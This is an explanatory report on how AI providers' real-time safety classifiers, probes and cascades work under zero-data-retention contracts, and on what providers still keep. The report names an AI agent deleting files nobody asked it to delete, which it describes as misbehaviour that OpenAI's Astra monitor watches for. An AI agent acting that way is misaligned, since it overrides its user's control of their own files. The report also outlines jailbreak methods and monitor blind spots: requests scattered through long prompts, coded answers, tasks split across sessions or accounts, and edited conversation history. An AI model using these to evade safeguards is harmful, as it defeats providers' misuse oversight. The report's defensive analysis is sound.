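# Real-time safety classifiers under zero data retention: what they catch and what they cannot see

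## What are stateless classifiers and zero-retention terms?

Businesses that build products on large AI models usually reach the models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and receive the model's answer. The providers forbid some uses. To enforce these rules, they run automated classifiers over the traffic and ordinarily keep a copy of it for some weeks so that other systems or staff can review it later.

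Under zero data retention (ZDR) terms, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers after processing them, apart from some stated exceptions. It therefore has to detect any misuse in the text while processing it. Customers need the provider's approval for these terms. OpenAI limits them to qualifying organizations, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, and they never applied to the consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

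### Scores, thresholds and memory

A classifier here is an automated system that takes in a prompt or an answer and scores how strongly it resembles some category of misuse, such as malware development. The provider picks a threshold, and the classifier flags everything that scores above it, including some harmless text. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags. If a customer sends a million harmless requests a day and the rate is 0.1%, the classifier flags a thousand of them. Raising the threshold reduces that number but lets more real misuse through.

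An inline classifier does its scoring while the request is running, so it can block the answer before the customer receives it. After-the-fact checking happens minutes or weeks later and requires someone to store a copy. It is too late to block the answer, but it can compare many requests, and a person can read them. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, released in an early version in November 2026, is a recent example of the second approach. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, describes occasional 15-minute scans over conversations that the customer stores in its own cloud.

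A stateless classifier scores each request without using information from earlier ones, so a prompt gets the same score whether it is an account's first request or the fiftieth variation on a refused one. Stateful monitoring does use information from earlier requests. Whether a check is stateful doesn't depend on when it runs, so an inline check could in principle be stateful, for instance by looking up how many flags an account has collected this week before deciding whether to block. Under ZDR, inline checks tend to be stateless because so little information is kept for them to look up.

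OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), posted on August 19, states that existing ZDR-compatible safety systems "evaluate each interaction individually". Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes Anthropic's older ZDR safeguards in much the same terms. Both descriptions appeared alongside the announcement of a replacement product, so the companies had some commercial reason to emphasize the old systems' limits. However, a company has little to gain from inventing a gap in safeguards it is still running, and OpenAI's statement fits what its technical documentation shows about how requests travel.

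### Four kinds of data

"Retention" can refer to several different things, and a good deal of confusion about ZDR comes from running them together.

- **Content** is the text, images and files in prompts and answers.
- **Scores** are what classifiers derive from content: a number, a category, a flag. A score can outlive the text it came from.
- **Account and usage records** cover who the customer is, how much it used and what it owes. OpenAI puts these under "system data" in its API documentation, together with analytics and support requests, and defines the term so as to leave customer content out.
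- **Application state** is data that a feature has to hold in order to work. A service that processes a large batch of prompts overnight must keep the prompts until it gets to them.

ZDR mainly covers customer content. It applies to application state only for some features, and it does not cover account records. OpenAI also offers a less strict setting, modified abuse monitoring, which keeps customer content out of the logs OpenAI uses to detect misuse but still lets the customer use features that store content as application state.

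### What one request contains

A request is one call to a model. It consists of the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and the answer returned. Including that conversation matters a lot for what a stateless classifier can catch.

Language models do not remember previous calls. The University of Cambridge's *Keeping track of information*, a teaching page for programmers, states that every call is an independent event and that programmers must manage anything they want carried over. A chat feels continuous because the model receives the earlier turns again with each new message. With OpenAI's models, the client (the customer's software) can resend those turns itself, or OpenAI can store the conversation on its servers and the client can refer to it by an identifier. The stored conversation is application state, so a ZDR customer has to resend the earlier turns.

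A single request from a coding agent can contain a lot of text because it repeats the session so far. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes a session of Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, which runs on the developer's machine and calls the model over the API. The developer asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README file. Codex sends that message along with its standing instructions, a list of available tools, the permissions that apply and the current working directory. The model replies with a shell command that prints the README. Codex runs the command locally, adds the command and its output to the earlier text, and sends all of it as a second request. This repeats until the model produces a closing message, in this case that it has added the diagram. When the developer then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, the next request contains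 the complaint and everything before it, including the original task, the file's contents, the commands and the earlier reply.

Bolin points out that each prompt is an exact prefix of the next one. An agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so a request late in a session can contain a long record of work. A stateless classifier that reads the full request can therefore judge the latest command in light of all the earlier ones, even though it has no memory of its own.

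The classifier cannot read anything outside that list. If the developer starts a new session the next morning, the new list won't include the previous day's commands. Nor does the list include a colleague's session, or one from a second account that the developer opened under another name.

Even within one session, a stateless classifier may not see the whole conversation. When the input list grows too long for the model, Codex compacts it into a shorter one. The shorter list includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the earlier turns, but the turns themselves drop out of later requests. An inline classifier could check those turns when they were first sent, but it cannot reread them alongside later ones. The client also assembles the history. Codex resends it faithfully because the agent would work badly otherwise, but someone who writes their own client can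 leave out any turns, and a stateless check would have nothing to compare the edited version with.

The Codex client resends the conversation history with each request. The API has an option that would avoid this, but Codex does not use it, primarily to keep requests stateless and to support ZDR customers. Bolin writes that storing the data needed for that option "would be at odds with ZDR". OpenAI instead sends the model's private reasoning to the client in encrypted form, and the client returns it in later turns. For ZDR customers, OpenAI keeps the decryption key while the customer keeps the encrypted data.

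### A request on an ordinary account

Suppose a developer's program sends a prompt to the Responses API, the interface that OpenAI recommends for conversations, on an account with default settings.

The request arrives with a credential that identifies the account, and OpenAI adds the usage to its account records. OpenAI's servers hold the content in working memory. If the content includes images or files, OpenAI scans them on arrival for child sexual abuse material. The model then generates an answer, and classifiers produce their scores.

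OpenAI may keep key/value tensors, the intermediate numbers the model computed from the prompt, in encrypted form on the GPU machine that handled the request. This avoids repeating the computation when the next request begins with the same text, as every request in the Codex session does. The tensors expire within 24 hours.

After the client receives the answer, two records of the exchange remain. One is the abuse-monitoring log, which may hold the prompt, the response and the classifier outputs. OpenAI keeps it for up to 30 days by default, or longer when the law requires it or when reasonably necessary to protect OpenAI's services or a third party from harm. The other is the saved response, a form of application state, which also lasts 30 days by default unless the developer sets the "store" parameter to false. If the developer attaches the response to an OpenAI conversation object, the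 text stays until someone deletes it.

OpenAI can reread the text for about a month, after which the log entry expires. If a classifier flags something on day 20, the earlier requests from that account are still in the log, each with its score. Account and billing records don't follow this schedule.

### The same request under zero retention

A provider handles a request the same way with or without zero-retention terms until it sends the answer. Until then, the content has to be in memory in readable form for the model to process it, and the classifiers can score it there.

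Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI leaves the customer's content out of its abuse-monitoring log and treats the "store" parameter as false even if the developer's program sets it to true. Anthropic's *API and data retention* makes an equivalent promise for what the company now calls Legacy ZDR. Anthropic does not store prompts or responses "at rest" (in durable storage, rather than in memory during processing) after the API has returned the response. If the account is flagged twenty days later, there is no earlier text to review.

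Providers still keep some data under zero-retention terms. OpenAI lists the cache of intermediate results, with the same 24-hour limit, among the qualifications to its ZDR-eligible interfaces. Anthropic holds its version in memory until the cache expires. Providers also keep account and usage records as before.

Anthropic tells customers that under these arrangements it also retains the results of its User Safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI's documentation suggests, but does not confirm, that OpenAI does the same. It treats classifier outputs as metadata derived from content, while ZDR excludes content from the log. "Stateless" therefore describes how these systems judge text, but not what a provider keeps about an account. A provider may know that a customer's traffic triggered a classifier nine times this month but have no way to find out what any of those requests contained.

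ZDR does not cover data stored by features that need application state, which is easy to overlook. Anthropic's batch service keeps data for 29 days, and its file storage keeps files until they expire or the customer deletes them, even if the organization has ZDR. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features. A company with a ZDR contract can therefore have a fair amount of content stored at its provider because one of its own programmers used one of these features. The contracts also make exceptions for flagged content, legal duties and certain models, which a later section covers.

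### Why customers want deletion and providers want logs

Confidentiality is the most common reason given for zero-retention terms. In its August post, OpenAI says its customers handle financial records, health data, business plans and proprietary research, and acknowledges that for many of them mandatory retention conflicts with security obligations or commitments to the people they serve. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a report that some firms go further and limit their use of the models themselves.

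*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports an experiment in which the cybersecurity firm Dragos planted trackable fake secrets in about two million prompts, waited to see who used them, and found breaches at three providers. In the worst case, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, thieves stole a couple of hundred cloud-access keys and tested some of them within hours. The experiment supports deletion, since nobody can steal from a log that does not exist, but it also shows that a ZDR setting gives little protection when a company further along the chain ignores it. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) adds that one AI lab fetched links from roughly two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero retention. Much of the trouble arose among routers and resellers that pass requests to whichever host is cheapest, so the results are weak evidence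 about direct contracts with large providers. They do suggest that customers have few ways to check from outside whether a zero-retention promise is being kept.

A provider that receives a legal demand cannot hand over text it never stored. OpenAI's terms allow it to keep 30-day logs for longer where the law requires it.

Providers keep logs by default because they need them to enforce their rules, and because some misuse only becomes apparent over time. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it needs some context over time to detect risks. Anthropic acted on the same view in June 2026, when it announced it would keep all customer data for its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days to help spot new kinds of cyberattack. According to Metz, the company acknowledged in a report that the policy would be unpopular with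 customers used to zero retention and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

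## How does a classifier check a request while it is running?

A provider can read the prompt first and decline to run the model, or it can read the answer as the model writes it and cut it off partway. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed accounts of classifiers they built for live products. OpenAI has published less about the design of each classifier and more about how it combines them.

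### One classifier on the prompt, one on the answer

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users can get around this training with prompting techniques called jailbreaks. Classifiers add a second barrier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, which used one classifier to check the model's input and another to check its output, in order to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

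The input classifier is a language model that Anthropic fine-tuned, or trained further, on one narrow task. The system puts the whole prompt into a template that describes the task, and the classifier returns a score. If the score is above the threshold, the main model does not answer.

The output classifier has less information at any given moment because the answer is still being written. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and most products show the tokens to the user as they appear. After each token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the stream when the estimate crosses the threshold. The user keeps whatever has already arrived, so if the classifier needs a long passage to become confident, the user receives that passage. A bug can also delay the stop. One attack in Anthropic's tests looked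 like a complete success until the team found a bug that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the testers' attack prompts to measure how much each part contributed. The model with only its ordinary refusal training gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16%, probably because testers had altered many of the questions so much that the answers were no longer very useful.

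### Making training data from a written policy

The "constitution" in the paper's title is a list of plain-language rules that define which content is harmful and which is harmless. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The harmless list includes common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found the harmless list essential because the classifier refuses too much without it.

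Anthropic then uses a model trained to be helpful, but not trained to refuse, to write questions and answers in every category. Another model removes any refusals. Next, software translates the examples, paraphrases them and wraps them in known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier trains on the same content in many forms. A further model generates new attacks. Finally, Anthropic adds a large pool of ordinary, harmless text collected from contractors rather than from its users.

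This process needs no customer text, so it suits zero retention. Anthropic can also change the policy easily by editing the rules and generating a new training set. Google DeepMind instead had cybersecurity experts curate and label attack prompts, and took many of its harmless examples from real user traffic after removing personal information (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

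Training the output classifier poses an extra problem because each label describes a whole answer, but the classifier has to judge an unfinished one. Anthropic trains it to predict the final label after every token. During training, the method gradually switches from the current score to the highest score so far. This matches live use, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer for good.

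### Where to put the threshold

The 2025 paper describes tests of two systems with very different settings. The first, a prototype that Anthropic made deliberately strict, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. It refused too much to be sold as a product, but it was the system that outside testers attacked.

Anthropic recruited the testers through HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for finding security flaws. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly every harmful question in a field. Each received ten CBRN questions and could earn up to $15,000. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and they filed 113 reports. No tester obtained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give,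 or more than five answers with the full detail.

The second system used smaller classifiers, many more harmless training examples and recalibrated thresholds, and it covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Paid testers did not attack this version, so the thousands of hours of testing and the 0.38% figure, which appear close together in the paper's abstract, describe different systems. In automated tests with jailbreaks held out from training, fewer than 5% succeeded, against 86% for the model alone. When the team applied its improved method to the wider CBRN rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

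Sharma and colleagues chose the second system's thresholds by trying many combinations for the two classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms. For example, false alarms could rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public dataset.

Kramár and colleagues minimized a weighted average of three error rates: false alarms on ordinary traffic (weight 50), missed attacks (weight 5), and false alarms on harmless security questions (weight 2). One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. This weighting makes sense because attacks are a tiny share of traffic (a later section covers the consequences), and a product that keeps interrupting ordinary users will not survive.

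False alarms on security questions carried a low penalty, and the probe that Google DeepMind selected for its further experiments flagged 6.7% of harmless security prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. Anthropic saw a similar effect in chemistry, where its classifiers increased false alarms more noticeably than they did overall. A company that works in one of these fields is likely to have a higher false-positive rate than the published average.

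### Reading the answer together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks, found in further testing, that exploited the separation between Anthropic's paired classifiers. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking prompt and had the model piece it together. Others persuaded the model to answer in disguised terms, so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that checked it without the prompt.

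Such tricks also make the model less accurate. When Anthropic tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who disguises a request this way is therefore likely to get less reliable instructions. But the gap between the two figures suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less, so the team did not want to rely on this penalty.

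Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the prompt and the answer together. It first scores the prompt alone, then reads the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the prompt still in view. A request that was split into pieces to hide it often becomes visible when the model reassembles it, and a coded answer is easier to recognize next to the instructions that set up the code. Anthropic built the exchange classifier by having its existing input classifier continue reading into the answer. This used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, because a larger model was reading the answers.

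In this round, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the testers' eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers found 13 such attacks on the old pair in 695,000 attempts, and 2 on the exchange classifier in 226,000. Cunningham and colleagues correctly report that the rate halved, but at the old rate 226,000 attempts would have produced only about four attacks, so the difference could easily be luck. Attacks that got every question answered also took longer to find against the exchange classifier, though there were few of them. The four on the old pair took 27 hours of work on average, while the only one on the exchange classifier took 100. The better reason to believe in the improvement is that the new design closes a gap that attackers had used.

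### Reading the model's activations

The classifiers described so far are separate language models, and running a second model over every request is expensive. A probe avoids most of this expense. When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations, and they carry a good deal of information about what the text means. A linear probe multiplies each of them by a learned weight and adds up the results:

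z = w · a + b

Here *a* is the list of activations at one token, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant and *z* the raw score, which a standard formula converts to a probability between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the only extra work is the multiplication and the sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on one mid-sized open model, while running even a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

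When a probe scores every token separately, a single odd word can push it over the threshold. Anthropic therefore trains the probe on averages over 16 consecutive tokens. In live use, the probe keeps a running average by combining each new token's score with the previous average.

The training labels describe whole conversations, which causes a problem when two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would label that paragraph "harmful" in one conversation and "harmless" in the other, teaching the probe to treat the two labels as equally likely. To avoid this, Anthropic weights each position in proportion to the exponential of its score, so a token with a score of 4 counts about 400 times as much as a token with a score of −2. The probe is then penalized very little for calling the shared opening harmless, but heavily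 for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation.

On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, the best probe let roughly 1.4% of attacks succeed, almost matching a separate text-reading classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than that classifier did. The two tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than averaging the scores of two text-reading classifiers.

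Only the model's operator can read its activations, so a customer using the model through an API cannot add its own probe. A probe also works only on the model it was trained on, so the provider has to build a new one for each release.

Google DeepMind's paper deals with long prompts, which are harder for probes to classify. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes to recognize cyber misuse in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model Google released in 2025. The simplest design averages the scores of all tokens in the prompt, so one harmful sentence among several hundred thousand tokens of ordinary code barely changes the result. The probe the team selected computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and outputs the highest. The table gives error rates for both designs, for an attention probe (an earlier design that learns which tokens to weight most), and for Gemini 2.5 Flash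 itself when prompted to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Newly generated jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
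| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The window almost completely solves the length problem without the need to train on long prompts, which would have raised the training cost 22-fold. But the selected probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, three times its miss rate on short attacks. The team generated these test conversations artificially, with a user who starts with innocent questions and becomes openly malicious over several turns.

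This limits the advantage that a stateless check gets from clients resending the conversation. The classifier can read the whole escalating exchange in the request, yet it still misses many that a human reader would catch. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many, but it flagged twice as many harmless security prompts and cost over 10,000 times as much to run. No method in the table performs well against jailbreaks written for the test, and Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

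### Cascades

A provider can have most of the accuracy of an expensive classifier without paying for it on every request. In a two-stage cascade, a cheap classifier reads everything and sends only the suspicious part of the traffic to a better one. The average cost is

cost of stage one + (share of traffic sent on × cost of stage two)

Suppose the first stage uses 1% as much compute as the main model and sends 5% of traffic to the second stage, which uses 50% as much. The average overhead is 1% + (5% × 50%) = 3.5%, compared with 50% if the second stage ran on all traffic. The saving depends heavily on the share of traffic sent on. For a customer whose ordinary business resembles misuse, that share could well rise to 20%, which would bring the overhead to 11%.

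Providers set the first stage's threshold low because a false alarm only triggers a second check, while an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second recognizes 95% of those, the two stages together catch about 93%, which is fewer than the second would catch by itself.

Anthropic's first cascade used a small classifier to read all traffic and send about 10% of it to a second classifier roughly three times as large. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request it reads, the first uses about 0.33 and the second adds an average of 0.10 across all requests, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the compute. Replacing the first classifier with a probe removes nearly all of that stage's compute.

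Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage Anthropic system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe scores every exchange as the model writes. When that score crosses a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In December 2025, Anthropic measured the system in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score live traffic without affecting what users see. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the exchanges passed on.

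| Anthropic system | Computing cost, relative to the old pair | High-risk attacks found / attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% in the last row is a fraction of the compute the older classifiers used, not of the main model's compute, so it matches the worked example only by coincidence. If the older pair added about a quarter to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the new system adds a little under 1%.

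The cost reduction is by far the clearest result in the table. The final system does slightly worse on refusals than the two before it. The paper's headline comparison is between the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% and the 2025 system's 0.38%, but the old pair that Anthropic tested alongside the new system had a rate of 0.073%.

The security results are encouraging but limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak. Testers in the paid program had not found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A failure to find universal jailbreaks therefore depends a good deal on who does the testing.

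Google DeepMind's cascade lets the probe decide more on its own. It passes prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores immediately, and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. Kramár and colleagues report that combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. The company has since put probes for cyber misuse into live versions of Gemini.

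### What the classifiers need to remember

None of these designs requires the provider to store content after the request ends. An input classifier needs the prompt, an output classifier needs the answer so far, and an exchange classifier needs both. A probe needs the activations, which the model produces as it runs, and one number for the running average. A cascade passes text from one stage to the next within the same request.

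The tests in both Anthropic papers score one exchange at a time, and Google DeepMind's score one prompt at a time, with any earlier turns included. The people attacking Anthropic's final system made about 114 attempts per hour of work, and the classifiers judged each one separately. A provider that counts flags per account would have noticed unusual activity quite early, so the published figures may understate what a full set of defenses can do against this sort of attacker (a later section covers repeated attempts). The figures provide little evidence about an attacker who splits a project into requests that each look harmless. Sharma and colleagues report that some testers did break harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts, but the scoring counted detailed answers to set questions, not progress on a project spread over many requests.

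Stored text played a part in the measurements. Anthropic's refusal rates come from its own live traffic, which in the 2025 paper was conversations of Free and Pro users. Businesses with zero-retention contracts may send quite different requests.

### The checks around GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its risk framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the checks around the model in more detail than the company usually gives. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, so the checks may have changed since.

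The first safeguard is the model's own refusals. With no classifiers attached, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Attacking models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so neither figure is a refusal rate for ordinary traffic.

OpenAI also runs every conversation through a two-stage cascade. In the first stage, fast classifiers, some of which read activations, check whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If any of them flags it, the content goes to a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, which is trained to classify an answer using a detailed list of threats. The reasoner blocks the answer if it falls into a high-risk category. OpenAI's first stage filters by subject, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. A subject filter is harder to fool with innocent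 phrasing, but it presumably sends most of a security company's traffic to the second stage.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced an additional check for uses it considers higher-risk. Activation classifiers monitor the model as it writes. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. A false alarm at the first step causes the user a short delay, whereas Anthropic's 2025 output classifier ended the answer as soon as its score crossed the threshold.

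False alarms that get through both steps are more disruptive. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, warns customers that the checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, gives a rough idea of the tradeoff. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%.

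OpenAI also had four private firms try to break the safeguards. The firms could see which stage had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users cannot, but they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches found new techniques for extracting help with developing exploits, and the company says it added mitigations. All these results come from OpenAI's account of its own product.

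Some safeguards around Astra depend on information kept from one request to the next. When an account reaches certain risk levels, OpenAI may review it more closely, switch the model to a stricter setting that refuses most dual-use cyber work, or ban the account. It has also widened the context that its monitors read for high-risk users. For some of these measures, a count of earlier flags would be enough.

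Astra also has a monitor that looks for misbehavior by the model itself, such as an agent deleting files nobody asked it to delete. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions alongside the conversation, and can pause or end the conversation when it detects something serious. It runs in parallel with the agent, so some harmful actions can happen before it intervenes. OpenAI says that the monitor respects zero-retention commitments and that, as a result, a detailed explanation of why it stopped something is not always available.

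Statelessness also limits this monitor. Some requests to the Responses API use neither a persistent record of the model's reasoning nor a WebSocket, a connection that stays open between messages. The monitor still reads these requests and can alert the customer, but they carry no lasting identifier for the conversation, so it cannot join them into one sequence of actions or pause the conversation automatically.

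## What may a provider still keep under a zero-retention contract?

None of these checks needs stored text after a request ends, so a provider could in principle delete everything. But every large provider's terms include exceptions that let it keep or review some data. Providers differ most in how they treat text that a classifier has flagged. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years, even if the customer has ZDR. OpenAI ordinarily may not keep a ZDR customer's flagged text. Its main exceptions are images that may show child sexual abuse, and customers it has warned in writing that certain models no longer qualify for ZDR.

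### OpenAI's two settings

As of November 6, 2026, OpenAI let approved API customers choose between zero data retention and modified abuse monitoring. If a company chose modified abuse monitoring and left the Responses API on its default settings, OpenAI would still store its text for a month as application state. Customers can also choose a different setting for each project, so two teams at the same company may work under different terms.

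OpenAI still keeps some data briefly under ZDR. Developers have little control over the 24-hour cache on the GPU machines. With GPT-5.5, requesting a memory-only cache returns an error, and with newer models developers can set only the minimum lifetime. OpenAI also keeps audio answers for an hour so that a spoken conversation can continue, and stores answers from background requests on disk for about ten minutes so that the client can collect them. All of this data expires too quickly to help much with an investigation.

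The Safety Retention clause allows OpenAI to start storing a customer's text again. If OpenAI thinks it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can notify the customer in writing and then make particular models ineligible for ZDR or modified abuse monitoring for that customer. When the customer uses those models, OpenAI may keep any content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read it. The customer's other requests stay under the old terms. OpenAI can also move a customer to Private Retention with PSP (explained in a later section), which encrypts stored content and bars staff from reading it unless the law requires them to.

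Safety Retention cannot recover requests that OpenAI has already deleted. The written notice also alerts the customer, so a customer that was misusing the models could stop, or open an account under another name. The clause is more useful when someone else misuses an honest customer's access, such as a user of its app or a thief with its credentials, because that person may never hear about the notice.

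Customers on either setting are also responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules, and for any legally required moderation and reporting. This matters most for companies that build apps on the models, because OpenAI may see thousands of an app's users as a single account, while the company can usually tell which user sent a prompt. It makes sense to give the company this duty, but the clause does not specifically require it to keep logs, and it would often struggle to investigate anything without them.

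### Images of child sexual abuse

Even under ZDR or modified abuse monitoring, OpenAI keeps any submitted image that its scan identifies as possible child sexual abuse material (CSAM) so that a person can review it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes a similar exception in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as of November 4, 2026, for Bedrock, the service through which it sells access to models from many developers. AWS checks images in prompts and answers. When it detects apparent CSAM, it may block the request, store and review the image solely to determine whether it is CSAM, and file a report with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

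US federal law (section 2258A of Title 18) requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs the national reporting system. They must do so as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of the material. A large company that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time, and more after that. Since 2024, providers have also had to preserve what they report for a year, up from 90 days. A private contract cannot waive these duties, so a provider that finds such an image has to keep it even if it has promised the customer zero retention.

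The law does not require providers to search for this material, but OpenAI and AWS choose to. A person needs to review any image a classifier flags, because the classifier may be wrong and a mistaken report could expose an innocent customer to a police investigation. The reviewer can only do this if the provider has kept the image.

### Anthropic's exception for flagged text

Anthropic doesn't need a separate exception for these images because it may keep anything that its safety systems flag. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* (as of June 8, 2026) gives the ordinary terms for business customers. Anthropic deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days. If its classifiers flag a chat as violating its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven.

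Legacy ZDR removes the 30 days of ordinary storage, but the exception for flagged text remains. As of December 4, 2026, Anthropic told ZDR customers that it may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged chat or session for up to two years. Whether Anthropic deletes a customer's text therefore depends partly on whether a classifier flags it. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic could keep a thousand harmless requests a day from the customer in the earlier example.

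One flagged request can also contain a lot of text. If a classifier flags the fiftieth request in a coding agent's session, the text that Anthropic may keep could include most of the previous 49. An investigator can then read how the user got to that point, but the carve-out doesn't help with the user's earlier sessions in which nothing was flagged.

Legacy ZDR also covers only part of a company's use of Claude. Anthropic enables it for one organization at a time, so a new organization under the same account starts without it. It does not cover the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for developers, so it does not apply when a programmer pastes a client's contract into the Console to try out a prompt. It also does not cover Claude for Excel or the chat interfaces in the Teams and Enterprise plans.

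For health data, Anthropic offers an alternative to ZDR named after HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. It allows storage but requires encryption, access controls and audit logs. The API also rejects most requests that use features the arrangement doesn't cover, whereas under ZDR it usually accepts them. The exception for flagged text also applies.

### Do the scores survive?

In a help page dated September 2, 2026, Anthropic sets no time limit on keeping classifier results under zero data retention. Its ordinary business terms allow it to keep scores from flagged chats for seven years, which can be five years longer than it keeps the text.

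OpenAI's terms leave open whether it may keep classifier scores, though keeping a score without the text would not obviously break its promise to leave customer content out of the log. OpenAI also has some practical need for scores. It can invoke Safety Retention against a particular ZDR customer only if it has reason to suspect severe misuse, and without stored text that reason would presumably come from classifier flags or an outside tip. This is an inference, though, so a customer that cares whether scores are kept should get the answer in the contract.

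A classifier score is much less sensitive than the text it was computed from, but it can still reveal something about the customer. For example, a series of biology flags on a drug company's account might hint at what the company is researching.

### Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud

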